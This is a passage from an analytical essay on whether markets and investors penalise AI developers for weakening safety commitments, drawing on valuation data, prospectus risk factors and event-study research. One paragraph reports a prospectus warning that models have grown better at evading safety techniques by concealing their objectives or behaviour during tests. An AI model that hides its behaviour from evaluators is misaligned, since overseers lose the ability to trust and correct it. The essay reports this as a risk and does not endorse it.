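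The choice of models also affects the result. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was near zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, a difference that Andrews and Farboodi's interpretation relies on.

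This research gives some reason to think that bond investors take transformative AI seriously. It can't show how likely they consider a catastrophe, and it is even weaker evidence of whether they would value a developer less for making one more likely. Share prices are even harder to interpret, because good AI might raise them while dangerous AI lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi found little consistent movement in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

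### Anthropic's warnings to its shareholders

Before listing, an American company must publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages deal with risk, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* that an earlier draft circulated among investors had 80 pages on risk and fewer than 50 on business metrics.

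Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company worry that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The full sentence, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), gives no probability or cost. It also refers to advanced AI systems in general, so it doesn't help investors judge whether Anthropic is more or less dangerous than OpenAI.

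Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. If buyers of an $800 billion developer accepted the lower figure and treated it like an ordinary chance of bankruptcy, they would take $80 billion off the price. But they might accept it and still take nothing off, because after extinction the money they saved would be as useless to them as the shares.

Anthropic also warned that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. If a model can hide dangerous behaviour during safety tests, a developer can keep its promise to hold back models that fail and still release an unsafe one, which makes the promise worth less to investors.

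Anthropic also called its safeguards against misuse incomplete and acknowledged that people had already got around them. Such admissions help protect the company legally, because shareholders who lose money will find it harder to claim that it hid the danger. A long list of risks is therefore a poor measure of how worried the company or its investors are.

Investors may well give more weight to the parts of the prospectus that affect sales. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was how "model misbehavior" would affect AI companies' ability to grow. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) scored Anthropic on governance and treated its reliance on suppliers as a risk that would affect the listing price. An analyst can study a supply contract and estimate the effect of losing it, but estimating the effect of a catastrophe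 is much harder.

### What insurers decline to cover

Some insurers, whose business is pricing risk, have tried to avoid covering AI risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

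An insurer can usually absorb one large claim. It struggles more when thousands of customers rely on the same model and a fault causes losses for all of them on the same day, because premiums from unaffected customers no longer cover the claims. Insurers may also be excluding AI so that they can later sell separate cover at a higher price. The exclusions are better evidence that insurers distrust their estimates than that they expect a catastrophe.

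Investors can see the same odds as insurers and still buy shares. An insurer collects a fixed premium and may have to pay out hundreds of times as much, while a shareholder can lose only the price of the shares and may see them multiply in value. Insurers' reluctance to offer cover therefore doesn't imply that the shares are too expensive.

Governments could shift the cost of accidents back onto developers by requiring them to carry insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how careful a company is, and to weaken the company's incentive to be careful when they can't. An insurer could charge a developer more for weakening its safety commitments, but it would need some way to check that the developer was keeping them.

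### Dangers that still reach the price

Investors can have reason to care whether a developer is careless even if they ignore catastrophic risk. A 5% chance of an accident that costs the company $20 billion lowers its expected value by $1 billion, more than the $0.8 billion for the 0.1% chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe. If the same shortcuts make both accidents more likely, the price will fall when the developer takes those shortcuts, even if it reflects only the smaller accident. Lawsuits and new regulation can lower the price in the same way, because investors can compare them with past cases.

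This works less well for promises aimed only at extreme dangers. A developer could cut its work on preventing biological weapons while improving its protection against ordinary hacking. Its expected legal costs might then fall even as the chance of a catastrophe rose.

Some investors also bear much of the harm that a developer does to others. A large pension fund or index fund may own a slice of nearly every listed company, so a catastrophe would reduce the value of its other holdings even if the developer's shareholders paid for little of the damage. Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company, and a $50 trillion catastrophe would take $20 trillion off the value of companies other than the developer. In the first case of the earlier worked example, weakening a promise raised the developer's value by $7.2 billion, of which the fund's share is $72 million. If the added 0.1% risk is a risk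 of this catastrophe, the fund's expected loss on its other shares is $200 million, so it should want the developer to keep the promise.

The fund might reach a different answer if faster AI also raised the profits of the chipmakers and software companies it owns. Selling the developer's shares wouldn't protect the fund, because the rest of its portfolio would remain exposed whoever owned those shares. It has good reason to vote against the managers or press them to keep their safety commitments, but little reason to offer less for the shares. Pressure from such funds could therefore change what a developer does about safety with little effect on its share price.

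## Measuring reputational loss without a public share price

A developer that weakens a safety promise may start to lose customers and staff months before anyone negotiates a new price for its shares. Until then, the only evidence of investors' reaction is partial, such as brokers' quotes or the values that mutual funds put on their holdings. The last column of the table assumes that investors privately value the developer about 5% lower than before.

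| Measure | How often it changes | Who or what can distort it | Likely sign of a 5% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-money valuation | At each funding round | The company and its lead investor, through the share terms | Nothing until the next round, then perhaps the same headline with better terms for buyers |
| Tender offer | Once or twice a year | The company, which helps set the price and decides who may sell | More staff asking to sell at an unchanged price |
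| Broker's quote | Daily or weekly | Brokers who want to attract trades, and the company, which can block sales | A lower quote, or shares that nobody buys |
| Mutual fund's mark | Usually quarterly, if at all | The fund manager's valuation committee | Usually no change |
| Closed-end fund or token | Throughout trading hours | Small investors chasing scarce shares | A change of about 1% amid much bigger swings |
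| Shares of a listed investor | Throughout trading hours | News about its other businesses | Well under 1% for a company as large as Microsoft |
| Borrowing cost | Daily for traded bonds, otherwise at each new loan | Partners that guarantee the debt | Little change unless lenders fear default |

### Why headline valuations mislead

Headline valuations ignore differences in shareholders' rights. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated that this overstates companies' value by 48% on average. They took the terms of each class of share from certificates of incorporation, the charters that American companies file with a state. They then modelled what each company might fetch in a sale or listing, on average four years later, assuming annual volatility of 90%, and calculated what each class would receive in every outcome. Their estimate of a company's value was the figure at which the newest shares were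 worth exactly what investors had paid.

The 2017 version of Gornall and Strebulaev's paper gives an example of a company that raises $100 million at a headline valuation of $1 billion. The table shows the effect of changing only the new investors' liquidation preference, the amount they are guaranteed if the company closes or sells cheaply.

| Guarantee to new investors | Headline valuation | Estimated value of the company | Difference from first row |
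|---|---|---|---|
| Their money back | $1,000 million | $771 million | – |
| 1.25 times their money | $1,000 million | $704 million | −9% |
| 1.5 times their money | $1,000 million | $637 million | −17% |
| Twice their money | $1,000 million | $514 million | −33% |

Suppose a developer drops a safety promise and new investors decide the company is worth 9% less. It can still report a $1 billion valuation if it raises their guarantee to 1.25 times the money they put in. They pay $1 a share as before, while the value of each common share falls from 78 cents to 70 cents.

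In August 2008, after its third failed test flight and during the financial crisis, SpaceX promised new investors twice their money back, ahead of all other shareholders, if someone bought the company. Its headline valuation rose 36% from the previous round, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its real value fell 67%. They don't accuse SpaceX of manipulation, since nervous investors might have demanded those terms anyway.

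Struggling companies may be more likely to offer investors better terms instead of accepting a lower headline price. Among 44 companies in the sample that had since listed, been sold or failed, those with more inflated valuations tended to have worse outcomes. That is a small sample, but a developer in trouble over safety would have the same reason to offer better terms.

The estimates also depend on how deals end. If investors never used their power to block a low-priced listing, the median overstatement in the 2017 version would fall from 37% to 27%. Comparing the terms of a developer's two most recent rounds is safer than applying an average correction. Most of these terms are in the company's charter, although companies may also give some investors extra guarantees in private side letters.

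Some buyers also join a round for reasons that have little to do with the price. Gestión's *Acciones de OpenAI pierden atractivo frente a las de su mayor rival* explains that existing investors may buy more shares because refusing could annoy the founders, then sell some of those shares in the secondary market.

### What employees and early investors can sell for

In a tender offer, the company and the buyers usually agree on a price with the last funding round in mind. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion. If far more staff wanted to sell after their employer weakened a safety promise, they could have lost confidence in the company. But people also sell to buy houses or to avoid keeping all their savings in one company, and outsiders rarely learn how many asked to sell.

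Brokers match sellers of private shares with buyers, and their quotes can differ widely. Мінфін's *Ажіотаж навколо Anthropic та тінь трильйонного мега-IPO SpaceX* (2026) reports that brokers valued OpenAI at $765 billion in April 2026, 10% below the $852 billion of its latest funding round. But the platform Forge Global valued it at about $880 billion that month, 3% above the round, according to Spider's Web's *OpenAI zezłomowane. Bogacze biją się o udziały rywala* (2026). A researcher could have found either a discount or a premium, depending on the broker.

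Shares may also have a quoted price when nobody is trading them. Around the same time, about six institutional investors asked the broker Next Round Capital to sell roughly $600 million of OpenAI shares, but it found no buyer among hundreds of institutions. Gestión attributes the weak demand to three causes unrelated to safety promises: OpenAI's rising costs, its slower progress with corporate customers, and a belief that Anthropic's much lower valuation had more room to grow.

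A shortage of sellers can push quoted prices up. In July, Anthropic's shares traded at an implied valuation of $1.2 trillion, 24% above the valuation in its May funding round. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* that brokers could find almost no sellers. A few eager buyers were therefore enough to set the price.

At the end of that month, the investment fund Situational Awareness had to sell Anthropic shares quickly after losing roughly $30 billion. Anthropic has the right to approve transfers of its private shares, so the fund could approach only firms that already owned some. *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund offered these firms a 20% discount and gave them a 12-hour deadline. The fund sold because it needed cash, but someone who saw only the price might have blamed bad news about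 Anthropic.

### How mutual funds value the same company

American mutual funds regularly publish a value, known as a mark, for each of their holdings. In *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds*, Agarwal, Barber and colleagues collected the marks that 235 funds gave to 334 kinds of private share in 199 companies between 2010 and 2018. They compared marks for the same class of share, so differences in shareholders' rights can't explain differences between the marks.

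Funds changed a mark only once every 2.3 quarters on average, and most large changes came around new funding rounds. By the end of the quarter after a round, funds had marked 86% of the new shares at the round's price. They also used that price for around 60% of the company's older shares, which often have weaker rights. If generous terms inflate the round's price, they can therefore inflate funds' marks too. Agarwal, Barber and colleagues found in *Do investors overvalue startups?* that funds valued their junior stakes in startups 43% above what a model of the different share classes would justify.

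Fund managers often value the same share differently on the same date. Agarwal and colleagues measured this disagreement by dividing the standard deviation of the marks (their typical distance from the average) by the average. Marks of $19 and $22, for example, give 10.3%. The average across fund managers was 9.6%, and in a tenth of cases it exceeded 24.8%. Funds under the same manager almost always agreed, probably because one committee set the price for all of them. Ten Fidelity funds with the same lower mark would therefore represent one opinion.

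Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that fund managers with larger private holdings or better access to information changed their valuations more often when there was no public news. If one of these managers cut its valuation of a developer soon after the developer weakened a safety commitment, with no funding round in between, that would be fairly good evidence that the manager had discounted the company for it. An unchanged valuation would be weak evidence that investors didn't care.

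Funds can also lower their valuation of a private company long after its problems began. The Firsthand Technology Value Fund had valued its stake in the solar company SoloPower at more than four times what it paid. SoloPower then raised money in December 2010 at the same share price as in its previous round, and the fund cut its valuation by more than 70%, though the company may have been losing value for years by then.

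### Prices that move every day

A closed-end fund has a fixed number of shares that trade on an exchange, sometimes at prices far from the value of what it owns. The Fundrise Innovation Fund, which had 20.7% of its assets in Anthropic, listed in March 2026. Within a week, its share price reached about 3,000% above its net asset value. Rules that stopped most of its existing investors from selling for six months limited the supply of shares. The price then fell 31% and 34% on consecutive days, according to Bloomberg's *Fund With Anthropic Stake Extends Drop in Stunning IPO Reversal*. A 5% fall in Anthropic's value would have reduced the value of the fund's assets by only about 1%.

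Another such fund, Destiny Tech100, closed on 8 May at about 173% above its last official asset value, which was then four months old, according to Primary Ignition's *DXYZ Stock Just Jumped 21% in a Single Day* (2026). By 19 November an investor claimed to have bought it at a 35% discount, in a post included in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Destiny Tech100 (DXYZ) trading at a 35% discount to NAV* (2026). Movements in the premium can easily hide any change in what investors think of one developer.

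Tokenised claims are digital tokens that track a private company's shares or promise part of the proceeds from selling them. They may trade day and night, but the holder often has only a claim on whoever issued the token. OpenAI and Anthropic (before it listed) barred secondary sales without their permission, so a token's price also depended on whether buyers thought the underlying claim could be enforced.

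Listed companies that own part of a developer have more reliable prices. Suppose a $3 trillion company owns a quarter of an $850 billion developer. A 5% fall in the developer's value would cost the company about $10.6 billion, or 0.35% of its own value, which is less than its shares move on many ordinary days. A $200 billion company that owned a tenth of the developer would lose 2.1%. SoftBank's shares should therefore be more sensitive than Microsoft's to bad news about OpenAI, though they also respond to SoftBank's debts and other investments. If a weaker safety commitment let OpenAI grow faster, Microsoft might also sell it more computing power, which would partly offset any loss on Microsoft's stake.

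Interest rates on loans to developers might show the danger more clearly. Lenders receive fixed payments, so they gain little if a developer releases models sooner but lose money if an accident bankrupts it. If weakening a promise added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of bankruptcy, and lenders would lose 60% of their money in a bankruptcy, they should charge about 0.06 percentage points more interest. Other news about the company's finances could easily hide such a small change. More of this evidence may become available, since Amodei said on the day of Anthropic's listing that the company hoped to earn an investment-grade credit rating and borrow (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

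### The missing comparison

Even with a perfectly accurate price, researchers would need to compare it with what the developer would have been worth had it kept its promise. In early October 2026, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, then to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). If Anthropic had also weakened a safety promise that October, these lower valuations would have looked like a severe punishment for it.

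Subtracting the market's movement would not solve this. The Nasdaq fell by more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's listing, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), but buyers cut their highest estimates of Anthropic's value by over a third.

A rival developer is affected by the same AI news, but the backsliding may also change the rival's value and distort the comparison. If a developer loses 3% of its value and its former customers raise the rival's value by 2%, the comparison gives a 5% loss. If investors instead expect the decision to bring strict regulation for everyone, both companies could lose 3%, and the comparison would show no loss. Investors also move money between rivals for other reasons, as they did from OpenAI to Anthropic in the spring. Two private developers rarely raise money in the same week, so the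 market may change between their rounds.

Another approach is to multiply the developer's revenue by the multiple that investors pay for similar companies, then compare the result with the developer's actual valuation. This misses any loss in value caused by lower revenue. Suppose investors value developers at 20 times revenue, and a developer has revenue of $45 billion instead of $50 billion because customers left over its backsliding. It is worth $900 billion instead of $1 trillion, but the method finds no loss because $900 billion is still 20 times its revenue. Similar companies are also scarce. Anthropic's revenue grew 1,300% in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU, and a multiple from an established software company would be of little use for a company growing that fast.

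A synthetic control combines several companies that didn't weaken their promises into one comparison. The researcher weights the companies so that the combination closely tracks the developer's value before the event, then measures the gap between the two afterwards. To judge whether that gap could be due to chance, the researcher repeats the exercise for each comparison company as if it had weakened its promises.

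Synthetic control, which compares a company's valuation with a weighted average of similar companies' valuations, works badly for AI developers because there are so few of them. With four comparison companies, the developer being studied will have the largest gap between its valuation and its weighted average one time in five by chance. To meet the usual 5% standard, a study needs at least 19 comparison companies. A researcher could add cloud providers and chipmakers, but those companies sell to the developers and may gain or lose when a developer weakens its safety commitments. The method also needs many earlier prices to choose sensible weights, and a private developer may have been priced in only a handful of funding rounds.

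### How large a discount anyone could detect

Random movement in a company's value grows with the square root of time. If a developer's value has a volatility of 60% a year, its standard deviation over seven months is 60% × √(7/12), or about 46%. A 5% discount is about a ninth of that, so it could not be detected from the change in value between two funding rounds. With Gornall and Strebulaev's 90% volatility, the standard deviation would be 69%.

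A listed share that typically moves 4% a day has a standard deviation of 4% × √3, or about 7%, over three trading days. Its annual volatility is roughly 63%, about the same as the private developer's, so nearly all of the reduction in standard deviation comes from the shorter period.

In the table, a change counts as detectable if chance would produce one as large less than 5% of the time, which is the conventional test. The calculations allow for compounding and assume the researcher has no comparison company to use for removing shared movements.

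| | Two funding rounds seven months apart | Three trading days around the news |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 46% | 7% |
| Smallest fall that would pass the test | 59% | 13% |
| Fall that would pass 80% of the time | 72% | 18% |
| Separate cases needed to detect a 5% average discount 80% of the time | About 630 | About 15 |

A 13% fall from Anthropic's first closing value of $1.3 trillion would be about $165 billion. Its shares also fell 13% between the opening and the close on their first day, which The Paypers attributed to investors taking early profits.

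If subtracting the movement of AI shares removed half the variance (the square of the standard deviation), the smallest detectable fall over three days would drop from 13% to about 9%, and eight cases would be enough to detect a 5% average discount. But if the news leaked over two weeks, the researcher would need a window of about ten trading days, which would nearly double the standard deviation.

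In the earlier worked example, weakening a promise raised an $800 billion developer's value by 0.9%. Detecting an average effect of that size would take about 470 separate announcements, even with three-day windows. Nobody has that many cases of safety backsliding, and several decisions by the same company in the same year would not count as separate evidence. A study that finds no significant effect could easily have missed a loss of tens of billions of dollars.

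### Signs other than price

Some of the worse terms that cause a reputational loss are visible before the share price changes. Departures are the easiest to count. If about four researchers normally leave a team each month, chance alone would produce ten or more departures in a month less than 1% of the time. Anyone using these counts would have to allow for people who leave because they have just received shares or sold some in a tender offer. What people say when they leave also helps, although those who quit over safety are more likely to speak publicly.

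Hiring costs would show whether the developer has to pay more to replace employees who leave. If it had to offer 1,000 specialists an extra $200,000 a year each, it would spend $200 million more a year. Continued indefinitely, that has a present value of $2 billion at a 10% discount rate. For an $800 billion developer, this is 0.25% of its value, which is far too small to detect in a share price but might be visible in job offers. Those offers would have to be compared with rivals' offers, because competition for AI researchers could raise pay everywhere.

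An investor may decline to join a funding round because it objects to the developer's conduct or because it has reached its limit on how much it can put into one company. Refusals are stronger evidence of reputational loss if several earlier backers stay out and cite safety as the reason, though most investors who decline will not explain why in public.

Contract terms can reveal pressure that doesn't show up in the headline valuation. New investors might ask for a larger guarantee, a seat on the board or the right to inspect safety tests. Fees can also differ. Gestión reported that in the spring of 2026 some banks offered clients OpenAI shares without taking the usual cut of profits, while Goldman Sachs still charged its usual fee for Anthropic shares, typically 15% to 20% of gains. A client could therefore pay less overall for OpenAI shares even if their quoted price stayed the same.

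### A protocol for a single case

These steps work for both private and listed developers, and a researcher should write down the choices before looking at the prices.

1. Date the news. Use the first day on which investors could have learned of the change, which may be the day of a leak. For a funding round, find out when the investors agreed the price, since the public announcement may come weeks later. Record whether anyone expected the change.

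2. List confounders, meaning other events that could have moved the price in the same period. In February 2026, the month in which Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, the Pentagon also ended a $200 million contract with the company. According to Мінфін, that dispute helped to increase demand for Anthropic's shares, so a rise in brokers' quotes that spring can't isolate the reaction to the pledge.

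3. Make the prices comparable. Use the same share count on both dates and check whether the newest investors obtained better rights. Anthropic's first closing price gives $1.3 trillion counting only shares already issued and $1.8 trillion fully diluted, so switching between them would create a false change of 38%.

4. Choose comparators, and explain how each might gain or lose from the backsliding. Repeat the calculation without the closest rival and on several dates when nothing happened. If the ordinary dates produce equally large changes, the result is probably noise.

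5. Collect departures, job offers and contract terms for the same period, along with figures from the previous year. Look for changes that began after the news.

6. State the smallest effect that the study could have detected, as a percentage and in dollars. Then give the range of effects that fit the data. If that range runs from a 10% fall to a 10% rise, the study can't tell whether investors discounted the developer, rewarded it or ignored the change.

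## Stock-price studies of corporate misconduct and ESG news

Researchers can study hundreds of frauds, pollution cases and regulatory fines at listed companies, but may never have that many cases of AI developers weakening their safety commitments. They usually analyse the listed-company cases with an event study, which tests whether a share price moved more than expected around a piece of news.

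### How an event study works

The researcher first works out how the share normally moves with the market. They take its daily returns over an estimation window, a period that ends before the news, and find the straight line that fits them best:

Expected return = α + β × market return

In the market model, beta (β) measures how strongly a share follows the market, and alpha (α) is the share's average daily gain or loss when the market doesn't move. For example, *Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) estimates both from 250 trading days ending 50 trading days before the news. The gap keeps early leaks from distorting the estimates.

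A stock's abnormal return on a given day is its actual return minus its expected return. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over a short event window, often from the day before the news to the day after. The extra days allow for leaks and investors who react late.

Suppose a listed developer with an alpha of 0.05% and a beta of 1.5 announces that it is dropping a safety promise.

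| | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | +0.4% | +0.65% | +0.20% | −0.45% |
| Day of the news | −1.0% | −1.45% | −5.00% | −3.55% |
| Day after | +0.6% | +0.95% | +0.50% | −0.45% |
| Cumulative | | | | −4.45% |

A loss of 4.45% is about $44.5 billion for a $1 trillion company. To judge whether chance could explain a loss of that size over three days, researchers divide it by the standard deviation of the share's three-day abnormal return. If the standard deviation is normally 3% for one day, it is 3% × √3, or 5.2%, for three days, and −4.45 ÷ 5.2 gives a t-statistic of −0.86. Researchers usually look for a t-statistic below −2 or above 2, so this fall could easily be noise.

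Averaging over many events reduces the noise. If 16 companies had the same average fall and their shares moved independently, the standard deviation of the average (its standard error) would be 5.2% ÷ √16, or 1.3%. The t-statistic would then be −3.4, which chance alone would rarely produce.

### Fraud, pollution and financial penalties

Accounting fraud causes some of the largest losses. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 cases that American regulators and prosecutors brought over false company accounts from 1978 to 2002. When the first sign of trouble appeared, such as an auditor's departure or the company's own admission of an irregularity, the share price fell by an average of 25% in one day relative to the market. It fell by a further 14% when the company disclosed an investigation and by 9% when shareholders sued. For the 384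 companies with enough data, returns relative to the market on all the news days added up to an average loss of 38%.

Fines and shareholder lawsuits account for only about 9% of shareholders' losses. Another 24.5% is what Karpoff and colleagues call the readjustment effect. If investors value a company at 1.5 times its reported assets, and it reports $110 million when it has $100 million, its market value is $165 million instead of $150 million. The extra $15 million disappears when the truth comes out, even if nobody changes the terms on which they deal with the company. Karpoff and colleagues attribute the remaining two-thirds to reputation.

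The estimate of reputational loss is what remains after the other parts are subtracted from the total loss, so an error in any of them changes it. To estimate the readjustment, the researchers used the largest write-off (a cut in the stated value of assets) that each company made in a single year while the case was under way. If the true readjustment were twice as large, reputation's share of the loss would fall from 67% to 42%. They think their method is more likely to overstate the readjustment than understate it, because companies write off assets for many reasons besides fraud. The average loss was $397 million but the median was $21 million, because a few big companies dominate the totals.

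A broken safety promise could cause a readjustment too. If investors learned that a developer hadn't tested its models as thoroughly as it claimed, they would raise their estimate of the chance of an accident. The price would fall to where it would have been if they had known this earlier, and a researcher who didn't account for this correction would mistake it for lost reputation.

The results for pollution are very different. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost significant market value when they broke environmental laws, but that the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. Companies with bigger penalties lost more value. The researchers measured two-day returns around the first press reports of 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova.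 They had documented fines for only 148 violations, so the comparison with penalties uses less than a third of the cases. A later replication with newer cases found smaller falls in share prices and again no significant reputational loss.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examines penalties that Britain's Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange imposed on listed companies between 2001 and 2011. These bodies normally announced nothing until they had decided on a penalty, so investors usually learned of the misconduct and the fine on the same day. Reputational losses averaged nearly nine times the fines, but the study found them only at companies that had harmed customers or investors, not at those that had harmed third parties.

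### Why the victim matters

These results fit the theory that companies keep their promises because they fear losing business. Investors who bought shares because of false accounts will demand better terms next time, and customers cheated by a bank can switch to another. People downstream of a polluting factory usually buy nothing from it, so they can punish it only through courts, regulators or public pressure. The company may pay its fine and keep selling on the same terms.

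The British study is the best evidence for this explanation because both of its results involve the same regulators and method. The contrast between American fraud and pollution is weaker evidence. Fraud, unlike pollution, casts doubt on everything else a company has reported, which could explain some of the gap.

Many AI safety commitments, such as those against helping people build biological weapons, mainly protect outsiders. If investors treat these commitments as they treat pollution rules, dropping one will lower the developer's value only by the legal penalties they expect, and there are none for dropping a purely voluntary commitment. Even a $100 million fine would be about 0.01% of an $800 billion developer's value. A commitment to protect customers' data is closer to the cases in which companies lost far more value than they were fined.

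How a developer breaks a promise could matter as much as whom the promise protects. If it openly announces that it will no longer pause training, investors have little reason to think it lied to them. But a developer that secretly skips tests described in its prospectus has misled its shareholders, so the fraud studies are the better comparison, even though the tests protected the public. Dropping a promise that protects only the public could also be expensive if staff leave over it.

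Severe harm to outsiders can also cost shareholders a great deal. A gas leak from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 3,000 people in 1984. Muktadir-Al-Mukit cites an estimate that the company's shares fell by 31.5%. Investors could see who had caused the deaths and expect courts to make the company pay, which may not be true of every AI accident.

### Smaller reactions to ESG news

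ESG news covers a company's environmental, social or governance conduct. Most of it concerns events much less serious than a prosecuted fraud, so it is a closer match for cases where an AI developer weakens its safety commitments without breaking the law.

Krüger (2015), in *Corporate Goodness and Shareholder Wealth*, studied 2,116 events at American companies from 2001 to 2007. Investors reacted strongly negatively to bad news and weakly negatively to good news. But they welcomed good news from companies with a poor record, which suggests that they distinguish between repairing a problem and spending shareholders' money on a cause. Investors could therefore react positively or negatively when a developer adds safety commitments.

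*Every Little Helps?* (Capelle-Blancard and Petit, 2019) examined 100 of the world's largest companies from 2002 to 2010 and found that bad news lowered their value by an average of 0.1%, while good news brought no gain. *Which Corporate ESG News Does the Market React To?* (Serafeim and Yoon, 2022) covered 3,109 companies from 2010 to 2018 and found that share prices responded to news likely to affect profits in the company's industry. According to Muktadir-Al-Mukit's summary, this was true of good news but not bad, the reverse of the earlier result. The studies may disagree partly because they used different databases, each with its own rules about what counts as an event.

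Muktadir-Al-Mukit's study used 44,859 reports of misconduct from 2007 to 2020 at 2,309 companies listed in the United States. When a company had several incidents in a week, he kept only the most serious one.

| Kind of news | Reports | Abnormal return over 3 days | Abnormal return over 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misconduct | 44,859 | −0.08% | −0.12% |
| More serious incident, influential source | 8,432 | −0.18% | −0.22% |
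| Minor incident, less influential source | 9,699 | +0.06% | −0.05% |
| All environmental | 14,507 | +0.01% | −0.04% |
| More serious environmental | 6,529 | −0.18% | −0.16% |
| All governance | 18,009 | −0.16% | −0.21% |
| Fraud | 6,166 | −0.41% | −0.70% |

The figures for minor incidents and for environmental news as a whole could easily be due to chance. The average company in the sample had a market value of about $75 billion, so the overall reaction is $60 million to $90 million per report.

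Investors reacted strongly to fraud and did not react to most environmental news, which fits the pattern in the misconduct studies. But these returns reflect both expected fines and lost reputation, so the more serious environmental incidents may have moved prices only because investors expected penalties.

Muktadir-Al-Mukit also tested 28 kinds of incident separately and reported the 11 that had significant effects. With 28 tests, one or two would be expected to look significant by chance. Correcting for this raises the threshold for the t-statistic from 2 to about 3.1. Fraud, corruption, dangerous products, workplace safety and breaches of national law meet this threshold in at least one event window, but waste and harm to local communities don't. Most of the kinds that meet it can directly hurt customers, workers or investors, although breaches of national law can hurt anyone.

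Investors might react less each time a developer weakens its commitments. Muktadir-Al-Mukit reports that stock prices fell more after a company's first incident of a particular kind than after a repeat, but only by 0.01 percentage points over three days and 0.03 over seven, which is too small to distinguish from chance. In the same study, companies in closely watched industries such as energy and chemicals lost 0.11% over three days, compared with 0.05% elsewhere. That difference could also be due to chance, but it may be relevant to AI developers, which attract similar scrutiny.

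*ESG News, Future Cash Flows, and Firm Value*, by Derrien, Krüger and colleagues, found that analysts cut their profit forecasts after bad ESG news, mainly because they expected lower sales rather than higher costs. The cuts were large enough to explain most of the fall in share prices after the news. Some investors also seem to act on their values. Gantchev and colleagues (2022), as described by Muktadir-Al-Mukit, found that environmentally and socially conscious investors sold shares after bad environmental or social news.

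Public anger may also lower a company's share price when the company faces no new fine or repair bill. According to Mirova's *ESG Reputation Risk Matters*, Nicolas, Desroziers and colleagues looked for sudden rises in hostile tweets about 100 large American companies from 2016 to 2022. They excluded rises within five trading days of an earnings report or news of a controversy. Share prices fell by an average of 0.29% on the day of a rise, with clear falls for social and governance complaints but no clear overall fall for environmental ones. However, people also complain about a company because its shares have just fallen, which may explain part of the link.

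Weaker rules don't always hurt companies that had gone beyond them. *Stock Price Rewards to Climate Saints and Sinners*, by Ramelli, Wagner and colleagues, examines share prices after Donald Trump's 2016 election and his choice of a climate sceptic to run the Environmental Protection Agency, which made strict climate rules less likely. Shares in carbon-intensive industries rose, at least briefly, but so did shares in companies with responsible climate strategies. The researchers attribute the responsible companies' gains partly to long-term investors who looked further ahead. Investors who expect strict AI rules to return might likewise reward a developer that keeps its safety commitments while governments relax their rules.

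### When a significant loss disappears

Research on cyber incidents shows that underestimating noise can make an average loss look more certain than it is. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues analysed 126 incidents at 48 North American companies between December 2013 and October 2022 in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Share prices fell by an average of 0.84% over three days, close to what earlier studies had found. The ordinary t-statistic was −2.58, which is statistically significant by the usual standard, but after the researchers corrected two biases it was −1.23 and no longer significant.

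The ordinary test treats the companies' abnormal returns as independent. But many of these were technology companies, and their shares may rise and fall together even after the researcher has subtracted the market's movement. Allowing for this changes the standard error:

Corrected standard error = ordinary standard error × √(1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of companies and r is the average correlation between their abnormal returns. The correlation was only 0.012, but with 48 companies it raises the standard error by about 25%. This correction alone moved the t-statistic to −2.10.

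The other bias comes from estimating the standard deviation of returns only from ordinary trading days. This estimate is too small because some shares rise and others fall by more than usual after a hack. When Maréchal and colleagues also used the spread of returns around the incidents, the t-statistic shrank to −1.23.

Hacks may still lower share prices, since the best estimate remains a loss of 0.84%. Taken at face value, the corrected test is consistent with an average effect between a loss of about 2.2% and a gain of 0.5%.

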